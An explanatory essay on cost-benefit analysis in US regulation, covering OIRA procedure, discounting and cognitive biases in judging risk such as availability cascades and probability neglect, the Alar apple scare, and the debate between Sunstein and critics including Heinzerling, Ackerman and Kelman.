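# Cost-benefit analysis and intuitive judgment in policy on large, neglected harms

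## What cost-benefit analysis is, and which errors of judgment it is meant to correct

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging public policies. An analyst lists a policy's effects, puts money values on them where possible, and compares the total costs with the total benefits. Since 1981 US presidents have required federal agencies to apply it to their most expensive regulations. The alternative, intuitive judgment, is to assess a harm from feeling, memory or moral conviction, without explicit calculation. Officials often use both in the same decision, and scholars have argued for decades about which should be used to correct the other.

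The argument matters most for large harms that are easy to overlook because they are spread thinly over many people, lie far in the future or will probably never happen. Psychologists have described several errors people make about such harms. Scope insensitivity means valuing a harm nearly the same whether it is small or many times larger. For example, someone who would give $20 to clean up one polluted lake might give only $25 to clean up fifty. The availability heuristic means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A traveler who has just watched footage of a plane crash may decide to drive, although driving the same distance is more dangerous. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. A parent who hears that a toy contains a carcinogen may throw it out just as quickly when the risk is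 one in ten million as when it is one in a thousand.

These errors bias judgment in different directions. Scope insensitivity leads people to care too little about the largest harms, while probability neglect mostly causes alarm. The availability heuristic can have either effect, depending on what has been in the news.

### A harm too small to notice

Suppose a pollutant raises the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of 100 million people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 100 expected deaths a year. US agencies value each expected death avoided at about $10 million or more, a figure they call the value of a statistical life. At $10 million each, the 100 deaths come to $1 billion a year, or $10 for each person exposed.

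If each of a million people would pay $10 to get rid of a one-in-a-million risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Dividing each person's payment by the change in risk gives the same answer: $10 ÷ 0.000001 = $10 million. The figure therefore describes what people pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person or accept in exchange for certain death.

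Hardly anyone would notice this pollutant. At current American death rates, roughly 900,000 of those 100 million people die every year anyway, so another 100 deaths would be hidden by the ordinary variation from one year to the next. No family could know that the pollutant killed their relative, so people who judge risks by the examples they can recall (the availability heuristic) would overlook it. A stake of $10 is not worth a letter to a legislator, but a company facing a cleanup bill of several hundred million dollars has good reason to hire a lobbyist. Multiplying the tiny individual risk by 100 million people makes the harm visible again.

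The same arithmetic can also calm people. Suppose the risk is ten times smaller, one in ten million, but newspapers have linked the pollutant to cancer in children. People might be very afraid. The expected harm would be 10 deaths a year, valued at $100 million, and a cleanup costing $2 billion a year would be hard to defend when the same money could prevent many more deaths elsewhere.

### The steps of an analysis

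The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major US regulations, set out nine steps for a cost-benefit analysis in *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a 2011 primer for agencies. The primer is named after the document in which an agency reports the expected costs and benefits of a major rule. In the first step, the agency explains what problem it wants to solve and whether private markets have failed to solve it.

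The agency then forecasts what would happen without the new rule. This forecast, called the baseline, includes changes that would happen anyway. If half the factories that emit the pollutant are going to close within five years, the deaths that their closure prevents don't count as benefits of the rule. The agency also chooses how many years to cover and analyzes several versions of the rule, including at least one stricter and one looser than the version it prefers.

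For each version, the agency lists the effects, first in physical units such as deaths, hospital visits or acres of wetland. OIRA asks agencies to include both good and bad side effects. For example, stricter fuel economy standards for light trucks reduce emissions from refineries but may also make the trucks less safe, and both effects belong in the total.

Few effects are certain, so the agency weights them by probability. If scientists think it equally likely that the pollutant causes 100 deaths a year or none, the expected number is 50, and the agency should report the range along with the average. The same weighting applies to rare disasters. A plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people causes 100 expected deaths a year. Spread evenly over 100 million people, that is a one-in-a-million annual risk for each person, the same as from a pollutant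 that kills 100 of them every year. The basic calculation treats these two harms as equal, though the pollutant would kill people every year and the plant would most likely kill no one for centuries and then destroy a city. The calculation alone does not settle whether policy should treat them as equal.

The next step is monetization, which means expressing each effect as a sum of money. The standard measure is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. OIRA prefers it to a total of medical bills and lost wages because it also includes pain and suffering. Economists infer it from wages and purchases where they can, and from surveys where no market exists.

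Costs and benefits often arrive at different times. To compare them, an agency uses a yearly percentage called the discount rate to convert future amounts into present value, which is what they are worth today. At a discount rate of r, a benefit of B dollars that arrives in t years has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)^t. In its primer, OIRA tells agencies to do the calculation twice, at 3 percent and at 7 percent. The lower rate approximates the return on long-term government debt, and the higher rate approximates the average pre-tax return on private capital.

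The agency then compares the options and, unless a law directs otherwise, should favor the one with the largest net benefits (benefits minus costs). The table compares three invented rules for the pollutant. Its last two columns assume that the pollutant kills people 20 years after they breathe it, so money spent on filters this year prevents deaths 20 years from now.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Deaths avoided | Net benefit if deaths fall at once | Net benefit after 20 years, at 3% | Net benefit after 20 years, at 7% |
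|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on the largest plants | $100 million | 50 | $400 million | $177 million | $29 million |
| Filters on most plants | $350 million | 90 | $550 million | $148 million | −$117 million |
| A complete ban | $1,200 million | 100 | −$200 million | −$646 million | −$942 million |

With no delay, filters on most plants are the best choice. The ban fails because saving the last 10 lives costs an extra $850 million, or $85 million each. With a 20-year delay and a 3 percent discount rate, filters on only the largest plants become the best choice, and at 7 percent they are the only rule that passes. The number of people who die is the same in every column. The final figure alone does not show how much it depends on the discount rate.

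Analysts leave taxes, fees and benefit payments out of net benefits, treating them as transfers because they move money from one group to another without using up resources. This makes sense for a pollution tax, because the cost to society is what firms spend on cleaner equipment, while the tax they still pay is revenue for the government. It can give odd results for a rule whose whole purpose is to move money. In *Reforming regulation*, a proposal from October 2026, Greg Leiserson gives the example of a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships. The Treasury announced measures against it in 2024 and expected them to raise over $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration later moved to reverse one part of these measures, its analysis found only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in paperwork for businesses. Such transfer rules made up roughly half of the rules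 subject to OIRA review from 2002 to 2023.

Some effects, such as those on privacy, human dignity or the life of a river, never get a number. OIRA tells agencies to describe these effects, give whatever physical measure they have, such as miles of cleaner stream, and explain why they could not go further. It also recommends break-even analysis, which calculates how large or likely a harm must be for a precaution to be worth its cost. In the primer's example, a water quality rule costs $105 million a year and nobody can price the cleaner rivers, so the agency has to judge whether they could reasonably be worth that much. In the same way, the ban on the pollutant would pass, with no delay, if its unpriced effects on wildlife were worth more than the missing $200 million a year. Deciding whether they are still takes judgment, but it is a narrower question than whether to ban the pollutant.

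### How the method entered US government

In 1981, President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 required cost-benefit analysis for major rules. Earlier presidents had asked agencies to consider costs. According to the Cato Institute's *Harnessing Regulation*, written that year, the new order went much further by barring agencies from proposing a rule unless they could show that its benefits to society outweighed its costs, except where the law forbade that test. The order did not explain how to show this for effects that are hard to quantify.

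In 1993 President Clinton replaced the earlier order with the White House's *Executive Order 12866*, which is still in force with amendments. Benefits must now "justify" costs rather than outweigh them, and effects that are hard to quantify still count, as do fairness and the distribution of gains and losses. Agencies must send OIRA their significant rules, which include any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. In *Federal Rulemaking*, the Congressional Research Service counted between 500 and 700 significant proposed and final rules a year from 1994 on. OIRA can clear a rule, with or without changes, or send it back. An order of February 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), extended this review to independent regulatory agencies, though the Federal Reserve's monetary policy remains exempt.

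The detailed instructions for the analysis are in Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget, OIRA's parent agency, first issued in 2003. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, and in January 2025 the White House ordered a return to the 2003 text. Both versions warn that no formula produces a good analysis, which takes professional judgment. Practice often falls well short of the instructions. Lisa Robinson, who has worked on such analyses for over 40 years, points out in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025) that agencies do not produce reasonably complete estimates for many major rules, and that for some they do not quantify the benefits. OIRA's review can also be thin. It has 90 days for each rule and may take 30 more, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favors stronger regulation,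 complains that many rules in President Trump's first term cleared review in a few days, some with "sloppy" analyses.

OIRA now keeps a second set of accounts alongside cost-benefit analysis. Executive Order 14192, also issued in January 2025, introduced a ten-for-one rule, under which an agency that issues a new regulation must identify ten old ones to eliminate, and OIRA adds up the costs that agencies impose and save. According to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, the office normally treats each action as permanent and discounts at 7 percent. The cost of a rule that imposes $200 million a year then has a present value of $2.9 billion, while a one-time saving of $200 million counts as only $14 million a year. These accounts exclude benefits to health or the environment, so filters on most plants would appear as a cost of $350 million a year, with no entry for the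 90 deaths avoided. The 1993 order still requires agencies to analyze the benefits of individual rules.

Statutes override executive orders, and Congress has not been consistent about whether agencies should weigh costs. The Clean Air Act forbids the Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*. The Safe Drinking Water Act, as amended in 1996, requires the same agency to determine whether the benefits of a new drinking water standard justify the costs. When a statute forbids an agency to base its decision on costs, the agency usually still prepares an analysis for OIRA and the public.

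### The dispute

Supporters of the method, among them the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, value it because it can show that a neglected harm deserves more money and that a frightening one deserves less. Opponents reply that pricing lives and wetlands distorts what people value in them, and that discounting gives less weight to people not yet born. Some opponents trust moral conviction over arithmetic, but many critics want better arithmetic, or want to keep it for the problems it suits. Leiserson accepts the method for many environmental rules but would drop the requirement to use it for taxes and transfers. Dan Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, objects that agencies overlook key benefits of the rules they are now rolling back, which is a complaint about the inputs to the calculation. Robinson wants more training and better data for the people who do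 the analysis. Evidence that intuition goes wrong does not refute these three criticisms.

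## The case that calculation corrects neglect and alarm

Economists usually defend cost-benefit analysis on grounds of efficiency. If the people who gain from a policy would pay more for it than the people who lose would want as compensation, the policy makes society richer overall. Many critics reject this defense, partly because rich people can pay more than poor people. Sunstein (2000), in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, tried to avoid this dispute by arguing that the most plausible case for the method is psychological, because people and governments make predictable mistakes about risk that the analysis counteracts. Someone can accept this without believing that willingness to pay should settle every public question, so he thought people with quite different moral views could agree on the method.

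The mistakes he lists include relying on the availability heuristic, picking up beliefs from other people, considering benefits without costs, overlooking side effects, judging cases in isolation, and being swayed by strong emotion.

### Errors and the steps that answer them

The analyst's forecast of what will happen with and without a rule should replace memory. Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then declines as memories fade. An analyst estimating the yearly chance of a flood can use decades of records, including records of floods that nobody remembers.

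Listing costs beside benefits addresses a different mistake. People who picture a danger want it gone, and may not think about what they would give up to remove it. Sunstein cites a study by Matthew Harrington, which found that frequent flyers would give up less money and waiting time than other travelers to reduce the small risk of an air disaster, even though they run that risk more often. They also stand in the security line more often, and Sunstein's explanation is that people pay more attention to probability when they can see what they lose by ignoring it.

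Agencies also have to look for side effects. US officials once considered making young children fly in their own safety seats. An analysis found that the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented because some families would drive instead. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) reports that this finding helped defeat the proposal.

Monetization is the remedy for judging cases in isolation. In a debate about one hazard, hardly anyone asks what the same money would do elsewhere. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, above indoor air pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up abandoned sites. Kuran and Sunstein think that campaigns and tax incentives for better diet and exercise could probably have saved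 tens of thousands of lives a year for much less, though they show no calculation for that number. If agencies express their results in dollars, an official can see, for example, that one program spends $50 million for each death it prevents and another spends $1 million. But each analysis compares only versions of one rule, so somebody still has to compare the analyses with each other.

### How alarm spreads

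The economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein described the availability cascade, in which a belief becomes more convincing because more people express it. Most people know little about any particular chemical, so they treat other people's worry as evidence, a process Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, some people have doubts but keep quiet, because anyone who questions a danger to children looks callous. Both processes fill public discussion with alarm. Examples of harm then come to mind more easily, and people who rely on the availability heuristic conclude that the danger must be large. This can happen without anyone being foolish, because someone who knows nothing about pesticides can reasonably listen to neighbors who may only have been listening to someone else.

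One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. About 1 percent of it is UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year study. Rats and mice given moderate amounts of Alar had no more tumors than usual, but those given high doses of UDMH did. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from these early results and warned that between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children would develop cancer, about one in 4,200 of those exposed. The television program *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked officials whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump.

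By the time the EPA announced its estimate of the risk from Alar, one in 111,000, demand for apples had already collapsed. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States that year. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people.

Kuran and Sunstein suspect that withdrawing Alar would have failed a cost-benefit test, but their own figures leave room for doubt. The environmental group's numbers imply that roughly 20 to 26 million children ate treated apples. At a risk of one in 250,000, about 80 to 100 of them would develop cancer. If every case were fatal, preventing them would be worth $800 million to $1 billion at today's value of $10 million per death prevented. The growers' losses came from the panic, and a quiet switch to other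 methods might have cost much less. If the United Nations panel was right, however, the benefit was zero. An analysis would not necessarily have kept Alar in use, but it would have improved on the skull and crossbones by narrowing the argument to which risk estimate to believe.

It might also have come too late. Kuran and Sunstein concede that growers could have stopped using the chemical before official investigators finished.

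Kuran and Sunstein don't want to stop every availability cascade, because some draw attention to serious problems that people have ignored for years. One of their examples is the struggle for black civil rights. Social pressure can also keep a danger out of discussion. In the early 1970s few people thought second-hand smoke was harmful, and those who did risked an angry reaction if they asked a smoker to move.

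### Outcomes without odds

In his 2002 essay, Sunstein separated probability neglect from the errors that the availability heuristic causes. People who use the heuristic are trying to judge how likely a harm is, while people who neglect probability hardly consider its likelihood. Part of his evidence comes from experiments, including one of his own in which students' willingness to pay to remove arsenic from drinking water rose much less than the risk did.

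Sunstein also cites the shark scare of 2001. A news search found 940 references to shark attacks in the month up to September 4. There was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased, and *Time* magazine put a person's chance of being attacked at about a thirtieth of the chance of being struck by lightning, but officials still adopted new regulations. Sunstein admits that outside the laboratory it is usually hard to tell which mistake people are making, and the shark scare could have come from either.

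Ignoring the odds can also make people too calm. Many people sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe" and treat the safe ones as zero. That may be sensible for one person facing a tiny risk, but not for a regulator responsible for millions of people.

An analysis deals with probability neglect by multiplying each outcome by its likelihood. US law sometimes demands something similar. In 1980 the Supreme Court required the federal workplace safety agency to show that a risk was significant before regulating it. The Court suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would not count as significant but that a one-in-a-thousand chance might.

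Some scholars think this picture is unfair to the public. The psychologist Paul Slovic holds that ordinary people care about things that a death count leaves out, such as whether people chose the risk and whether it falls equally on everyone. Sunstein agrees that some of these things matter, and says governments should worry more about a risk concentrated among poor people. He still believes that probability neglect explains much of the disagreement between experts and the public over sharks, nuclear power and terrorism, though he does not measure how much.

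He also thinks governments should sometimes take excessive fear into account, because fear is unpleasant and frightened people waste money and effort on precautions. If reassurance doesn't work, he argues, regulation is justified when reducing the fear is worth the cost. Cleaning up the frightening pollutant in the earlier example would cost $1.9 billion a year more than the avoided deaths are worth. If each of the 100 million people exposed to it would pay more than $19 a year to stop worrying, the cleanup's benefits would exceed its costs.

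This is a large concession, because it allows the public's mistake back into the calculation as a benefit and rewards campaigners for frightening people. Sunstein limits the damage by insisting that the agency still assess the probability of harm. He also suggests that officials who want to calm people should often change the subject, since even reassuring talk about a small risk tends to increase concern. Where nobody can assign probabilities (Knightian uncertainty), he accepts that it can make sense to pay attention to the worst outcome.

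### Whether better beliefs require prices

Christiansen (2018), in *On the Cognitive Argument for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, replied that Sunstein had combined two separate arguments. The first is that estimating risks and listing costs corrects false beliefs about how large a danger is and stops people from overlooking what a precaution costs. Christiansen accepts this argument. The second is that governments spend far more to prevent some deaths than others, and that putting a consistent monetary value on each death avoided would remove the inconsistency. Christiansen rejects this argument because he does not think that using very different values for a statistical life is an error of thought.

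He considers two reasons for calling it an error. The first is that it defeats the government's own purposes. If a government's only aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible, spending $50 million per life on one program and $1 million on another is a mistake, since moving money from the first to the second would save more people. But a government may also want to protect people from dangers that others impose on them, and it can then consistently pay more to keep poison out of a town's water than to make skiing safer. The second reason is that a government should treat like cases alike. But whether skiers and the town's residents are like cases is a moral question, and someone who knows all the risks exactly can still answer no.

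Sunstein can hardly reject this, because he and Kuran had already written that people may legitimately find some risks less acceptable than others of the same size. A supporter could respond by openly giving some deaths a higher dollar value, which keeps monetization but gives up the single price. Officials also have to trade deaths against dollars whether or not they write down a price, but break-even analysis lets them do that one rule at a time, without a fixed price. Supporters who want a single price for every life therefore need another argument, and the obvious one is the efficiency defense that Sunstein had hoped to do without. Critics who object to pricing lives at all can accept everything in the first argument.

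### Biased regulators and unnoticed harms

Regulators can make the same mistakes as everyone else. Cooper (2012), in *Behavioral Economics and Biased Regulators*, a paper for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, describes several ways this could happen. Officials who have just dealt with an accident may overestimate the chance of another. Once they have settled on a theory, they may read contrary evidence as support for it. They may also expect too much of their own rules. A company that keeps making mistakes is likely to fail, but the effects of a bad rule may appear only after the official responsible has left. Cooper draws on psychological research about people in general and does not test whether regulators behave this way.

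*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) argues that governments under public pressure neglect probabilities much as citizens do. Kuran and Sunstein add that experts with scientific models can be more overconfident than laypeople when events are hard to predict. An analyst who wants a rule to pass can also choose a pessimistic baseline or the highest plausible number of deaths avoided. The best reply is that the analyst has to write these choices down, so opponents can find them. Cooper's remedies also depend on criticism from people with a different outlook. He suggests that agencies appoint an internal team to attack their proposals, or ask economists for a separate recommendation, as the Federal Trade Commission does.

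These reasons suggest that analysis could improve decisions, but they do not show that it has. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that understanding cascades does not establish that the method is useful, and that "the proof would lie in its implementation." An analysis seems to have changed the decision on child safety seats, but a single case chosen by supporters cannot show how often that happens, or how often an analysis only justifies a choice officials have already made.

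The argument is weakest for harms that nobody has noticed. Agencies usually begin an analysis when they are already considering a rule, and Cooper points out that their leaders are likely to hear of a problem only when staff or politicians ask them to act. In *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, Sunstein (2006) expected that if the United States took a stronger stand on climate change, it would probably be because of incidents that seemed to show serious and tangible harm. If so, the availability heuristic influences which harms officials examine, and calculation corrects their response afterward. This protects well against another shark scare but does much less for the victims of an unnoticed pollutant that kills 100 people a year out of 100 million, because nobody has a reason to multiply the small individual risk by the population.

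Kuran and Sunstein wanted other institutions to do this searching. They proposed a congressional committee to rank risks across government, and a stronger OIRA with the authority to set priorities and the duty to make sure major risks receive attention.

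## The case that putting prices on harms distorts values

In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the law professors Matthew Adler and Eric Posner (1999), who defend the method, wrote that it had never been more popular with US agencies or had a worse reputation among American academics. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman (2002) set out the critics' case in *Pricing the Priceless*. They object to turning deaths and damage into dollars and adding them up. They accept estimates of how many people a pollutant kills, and they praise the scientific work behind the Environmental Protection Agency's study of arsenic in drinking water. Their book *Priceless* (2004) extended the argument.

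Some of their objections, such as the objection that it is wrong to put a price on a life, would stand even if agencies did every analysis perfectly. Others concern practice, such as the complaint that analysts ignore benefits they cannot measure. A study of real analyses can test only the objections about practice.

### A price on life

Agencies defend the value of a statistical life by saying that it prices small risks of death, not anyone's life. Heinzerling and Ackerman reply that if a life has infinite value, so does avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death, because a millionth of infinity is still infinity.

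This argument can't be right as it stands, because people accept one-in-a-million risks of death all the time to save a few minutes. Someone who put an infinite value on avoiding such risks could never cross a street. Heinzerling and Ackerman make a better argument, later made by Christiansen too, that equal risks can deserve different treatment. A day of downhill skiing, a day of construction work and drinking 20 liters of water at the old legal limit for arsenic each carry a little less than a one-in-a-million chance of death. Heinzerling and Ackerman would clean up the water first, because nobody agreed to drink arsenic.

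In *Your Money or Your Life* (2004), his review of *Priceless*, Sunstein concedes that a single figure for every kind of death is crude. But he argues that governments put a price on life whether they admit it or not. Nobody proposes to remove all carbon monoxide from the air, because that would mean giving up gasoline engines. Any weaker limit leaves some deaths that more money could have prevented, and Sunstein wants officials to say openly how much they are willing to spend.

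Steven Kelman, a Harvard policy scholar, had already answered this point in *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981). He imagines regulators who approve a rule that costs $1 billion and saves 100 lives. In effect they have valued each life at $10 million or more, but they may never have thought of that number. They judged the rule worthwhile, and somebody else calculated the price per life afterward. In a cost-benefit analysis, analysts set the price first and derive the decision from it.

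Kelman is right about the order of events, but the division is still worth doing. If the same regulators then reject a rule that would save 1,000 lives for $1 billion, they should be able to explain why. Three government economists, Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito, similarly warned that officials who refuse to calculate may sacrifice lives needlessly. Their warning appears in a set of replies to Kelman, *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (DeLong and others, 1981). Checking for such cases requires only a list of what each rule costs and how many deaths it prevents, so Kelman could accept the check without setting a price on life in advance.

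### Values without a common scale

Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no single scale can measure both. In Kelman's example, an explorer dying in the Arctic asks his friend to come back in ten years and light a candle on the spot. The friend promises and tells nobody. Ten years later, the trip would be a great nuisance and benefit no one, so going would be wrong under a method that adds up satisfactions. Kelman thinks most of us would disagree, because a promise counts for something apart from its results. He does not treat duties and rights as absolute. In his view, when they conflict with each other or with people's welfare, we have to deliberate and treat costs and benefits as one consideration among several.

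The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1993) bases her theory in *Value in Ethics and Economics* on the idea that there are many kinds of value, and rejects cost-benefit analysis for that reason. In the chapter on safety and environmental quality, she argues that human life and the environment are not mere commodities, and that an analysis that treats them as such misses their role in public life.

Kelman also believes that putting a price on something can make people value it less. Praise loses its worth if anyone can buy it, and people protect some things partly by declaring that they are not for sale. He compares cost-benefit analysis to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. This is a prediction about behavior, unlike the rest of his argument, and psychologists have run experiments on how people react to "taboo" trades of money for things they consider not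 for sale.

James DeLong, a lawyer who also replied to Kelman, thought the idea of specially valued things was silly as a guide to personal decisions, because people who treasure their families still phone home less often when long-distance calls are expensive. The economist Robert Solow had more sympathy, and had once written that it might be socially destructive to admit that certain things are routinely exchangeable. But he pointed out that comparing such things does not have to involve money. A health service that chooses between hospital beds and preventive care is trading lives against lives. Solow suggested that Kelman read "willingness to pay" as "willingness to sacrifice." The economist Wilfred Beckerman rejects the claim that nature has a unique moral value of its own, but accepts that people's reasons for protecting it are often not on the same scale as their reasons for buying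 ordinary goods.

Adler and Posner can accept much of this, since they do not think a policy is right just because its measured benefits exceed its costs. In an article on the D.C. Bar's website, Adler calls the method a "rough and workable proxy" for people's overall well-being. Agencies need a fairly cheap and open way to decide, and he thinks this one usually points toward policies that make people better off. Adler and Posner do require that people's preferences be undistorted, or that analysts be able to reconstruct what those preferences would have been without the distortion. According to *Regulatory tool*, a review of their 2006 book in Issues in Science and Technology, they largely dismiss the objection that some things are priceless.

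This defense holds only if officials who use cost-benefit analysis make better decisions than officials who use something else, which is partly a question of fact. It does not require a common scale for everything that matters, because a proxy can be useful without being perfect.

### Shoppers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a commercial ski resort in a nearby wilderness but would ski there if somebody built it. Heinzerling and Ackerman see no contradiction, because the students opposed the resort as citizens and would use it as consumers. An analyst who looked only at spending on lift tickets would conclude that the students wanted the resort. Kelman adds that people sometimes want the law to be better than they are, as when people who show racial prejudice in daily life support laws against discrimination.

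Values inferred from private choices also leave out concern for others. Wages for dangerous jobs may show what workers would accept for a risk to themselves, but not what they would give to protect their children or a stranger. But counting this concern would not always raise the total, because people who care about a neighbor's overall welfare care about the cost of protecting her, such as a higher water bill, as well as her safety.

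Butters, Calfee and Ippolito doubted that officials could find out what citizens want without cost-benefit analysis. They argued that if car buyers want the government to require more safety than they would choose for themselves, any objective way of finding out how much more would be part of such an analysis. Without one, they feared, regulators could present their own crusades, or favors to special interests, as public values. Solow agreed that private choices may be a bad measure of what a society would sacrifice, but called this an error of technique. A survey could ask people how they would vote on the ski resort if they knew what it would cost to stop it.

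That would not satisfy the philosopher Henry Richardson, whom Heinzerling and Ackerman cite. He objects that the method freezes people's preferences before they have had a chance to discuss the issue, learn something and change their minds.

Analysts also have to decide who owns what. A homeowner will usually demand far more money to give up a mountain view than she would pay to have an obstruction removed. Kelman points out that the analyst must therefore decide whether she has a right to the view before measuring its value. Solow replied that economics textbooks already cover the difference between the two amounts. They do name both measures, but choosing between them is still a judgment about rights.

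### Income and the people who bear the harm

When benefits are priced by what people will pay, rich people's trifles can count for more than poor people's necessities. Agencies reduce this problem by using the same average value of a statistical life for everyone, but the problem remains for other benefits, and a uniform value can leave poor people worse off when they pay for the rule. In a 2007 article, Sunstein argued that if poor people would pay $120 for health insurance but can afford only $60, a government that makes them pay $120 does not help them. He would prefer to give them more money.

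Sunstein illustrated the case for willingness to pay with an imaginary city called Paretoville, where everyone is well informed, self-interested and equally rich. In *Wasting Away in Paretoville* (2007), Heinzerling and Ackerman replied that the city is too unlike the real world to be a starting point, because real people lack information, pollute each other's air and depend on public goods that nobody can buy alone. Sunstein had also accepted that one person's welfare can be greater than another's. They argued that he therefore could not deny that $20 might do a desperately poor person more good than it does a rich one. In that case, they argued, dollars are a bad measure of welfare, and he should abandon both willingness to pay and the analysis that depends on it.

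Sunstein (2007), in *On Fairy Tales*, agreed that welfare is what matters and that redistribution can be justified even if it is inefficient. Governments have no way to measure welfare directly, but he thought monetary values still give officials relevant information, as long as they also ask who gains, who loses and whether people knew enough to choose well. By this point the two sides differed mainly over whether a flawed measure is better than none.

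Distributional weights are one way to correct the measure. The analyst multiplies each person's gains and losses by a factor that is larger for poorer people. Suppose a rule costs shareholders $12 million and provides benefits for which families would pay $8 million. The shareholders have incomes of $200,000 and the families have incomes of $40,000. Without weights, the rule has a net cost of $4 million. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, a shareholder's dollar counts a fifth as much as a family's. The weighted cost is then $2.4 million, and the rule has a net benefit of $5.6 million.

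Heinzerling and Ackerman wrote in 2007 that someone might defend measuring willingness to pay as a percentage of income, though they knew of nobody who had proposed it. The weights in this example measure it that way. Heinzerling and Ackerman's objection about income is therefore an objection to using unweighted dollars, and someone could accept it and still add up costs and benefits.

Using weights brings redistribution into every rule. Sunstein generally prefers to redistribute money directly, although he worries about incentives. Heinzerling and Ackerman are less worried, and note that the US economy grew by 3.7 percent a year from 1950 to 1963, when the top income tax rate was 91 percent. This shows that an economy can grow with such a high top tax rate, but not that the rate does no economic harm. Hemel (2025) argues that an analyst should count both the benefits and the costs of redistribution,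 or neither. Traditional analysis counts neither, so he considers it as consistent as a full welfare analysis, which counts both. He thinks the choice between them depends on political questions, such as how accountable the officials in charge are to voters.

Income weights cannot account for the wrong of putting a toxic dump in a town because of its residents' race. Hsu (2005), in *On the Role of Cost-Benefit Analysis in Environmental Law*, another review of *Priceless*, finds no effective way to price the injustice of being chosen for harm. An agency can report who lives near the dump, but its total of costs and benefits will not include the wrong done to them. Adler acknowledges that some people who die young under policies that pass the test would have lived much longer under other policies. He still thinks such a policy can be justified if other people gain enough.

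Kelman would ask whether the victims had a right to protection. For example, asthmatics may have a right not to be made to suffer so that everyone else can be a little richer. DeLong replied with two versions of the same choice. In one, cleaner air lets a single asthmatic stay in town, but 1,000 workers lose their jobs. In the other, it lets 1,000 asthmatics stay, and one worker loses a job. Anyone who thinks these cases differ needs the numbers, even if they also believe in rights.

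### Missing benefits and doubtful numbers

Someone who accepts all these replies can still object to what agencies do. An official who rejects the ban on the invented pollutant because of its $200 million net cost treats the unpriced wildlife as worthless. The written description that OIRA asks for may have little influence beside a dollar total. Ashford (1981), in *Alternatives to Cost-Benefit Analysis in Regulatory Decisions*, warned that costs are easier to quantify than benefits, but that the cost estimates are no more reliable. If so, the effects missing from the total will mostly be benefits.

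Heinzerling and Ackerman think the gaps are unavoidable because analysts have to create each artificial price with a study and keep it up to date, while markets produce prices almost for free. When the EPA analyzed arsenic, nobody had estimated the value of avoiding a nonfatal case of bladder cancer, so the agency used a figure for chronic bronchitis.

The arsenic rule also provided the best evidence that the final numbers can be arbitrary. *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite* (Sinden 2004) cites Sunstein's own case study, in which reasonable estimates of the rule's benefits ranged from $13 million, far below the costs, to $3.4 billion, far above them. Sinden admits that other legal standards are vague too, but she objects that the numbers look scientific, which hides the value judgments behind them and favors whoever can hire the economist with the best credentials. The legal scholar Douglas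 Kysar agrees that choosing how to measure value is an ethical and political act, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Objectively* in The New Atlantis. An agency can at least expose the uncertainty by publishing the whole range, but this helps only if officials look at more than the midpoint.

Supporters have relied on doubtful numbers as well. For years they used tables of the cost of saving a life to argue that regulation was wildly inconsistent. One study included a chloroform standard for 48 pulp mills that would cost $99 billion for each year of life saved. Heinzerling and Ackerman reply that the government had never proposed this standard or any of the other paper mill controls they list from the study. Later research with the same data concluded that the United States could save up to 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by spending its money on the cheapest measures. That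 estimate is too high to the extent that it relies on redirecting money nobody was going to spend.

The critics also think the method leads to deregulation. Sunstein's counterexample is a 2002 White House letter that helped lead to a rule requiring food labels to list trans fats. The government expected the rule to save hundreds of lives a year. One favorable case cannot settle whether the method is biased, and Heinzerling, Ackerman and Rachel Massey later examined how past environmental decisions would have fared under cost-benefit analysis.

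### What the critics would use instead

Sinden favors standards that Congress already uses. Under a feasibility or technology standard, an agency requires the best controls that an industry can install and afford. For the invented pollutant, this might mean filters on most plants, which the basic analysis also recommends, but nobody would have to price a life. However, what a pure feasibility standard requires doesn't depend on how much good the filters do. It would require the same filters whether the pollutant killed one person a year or 10,000.

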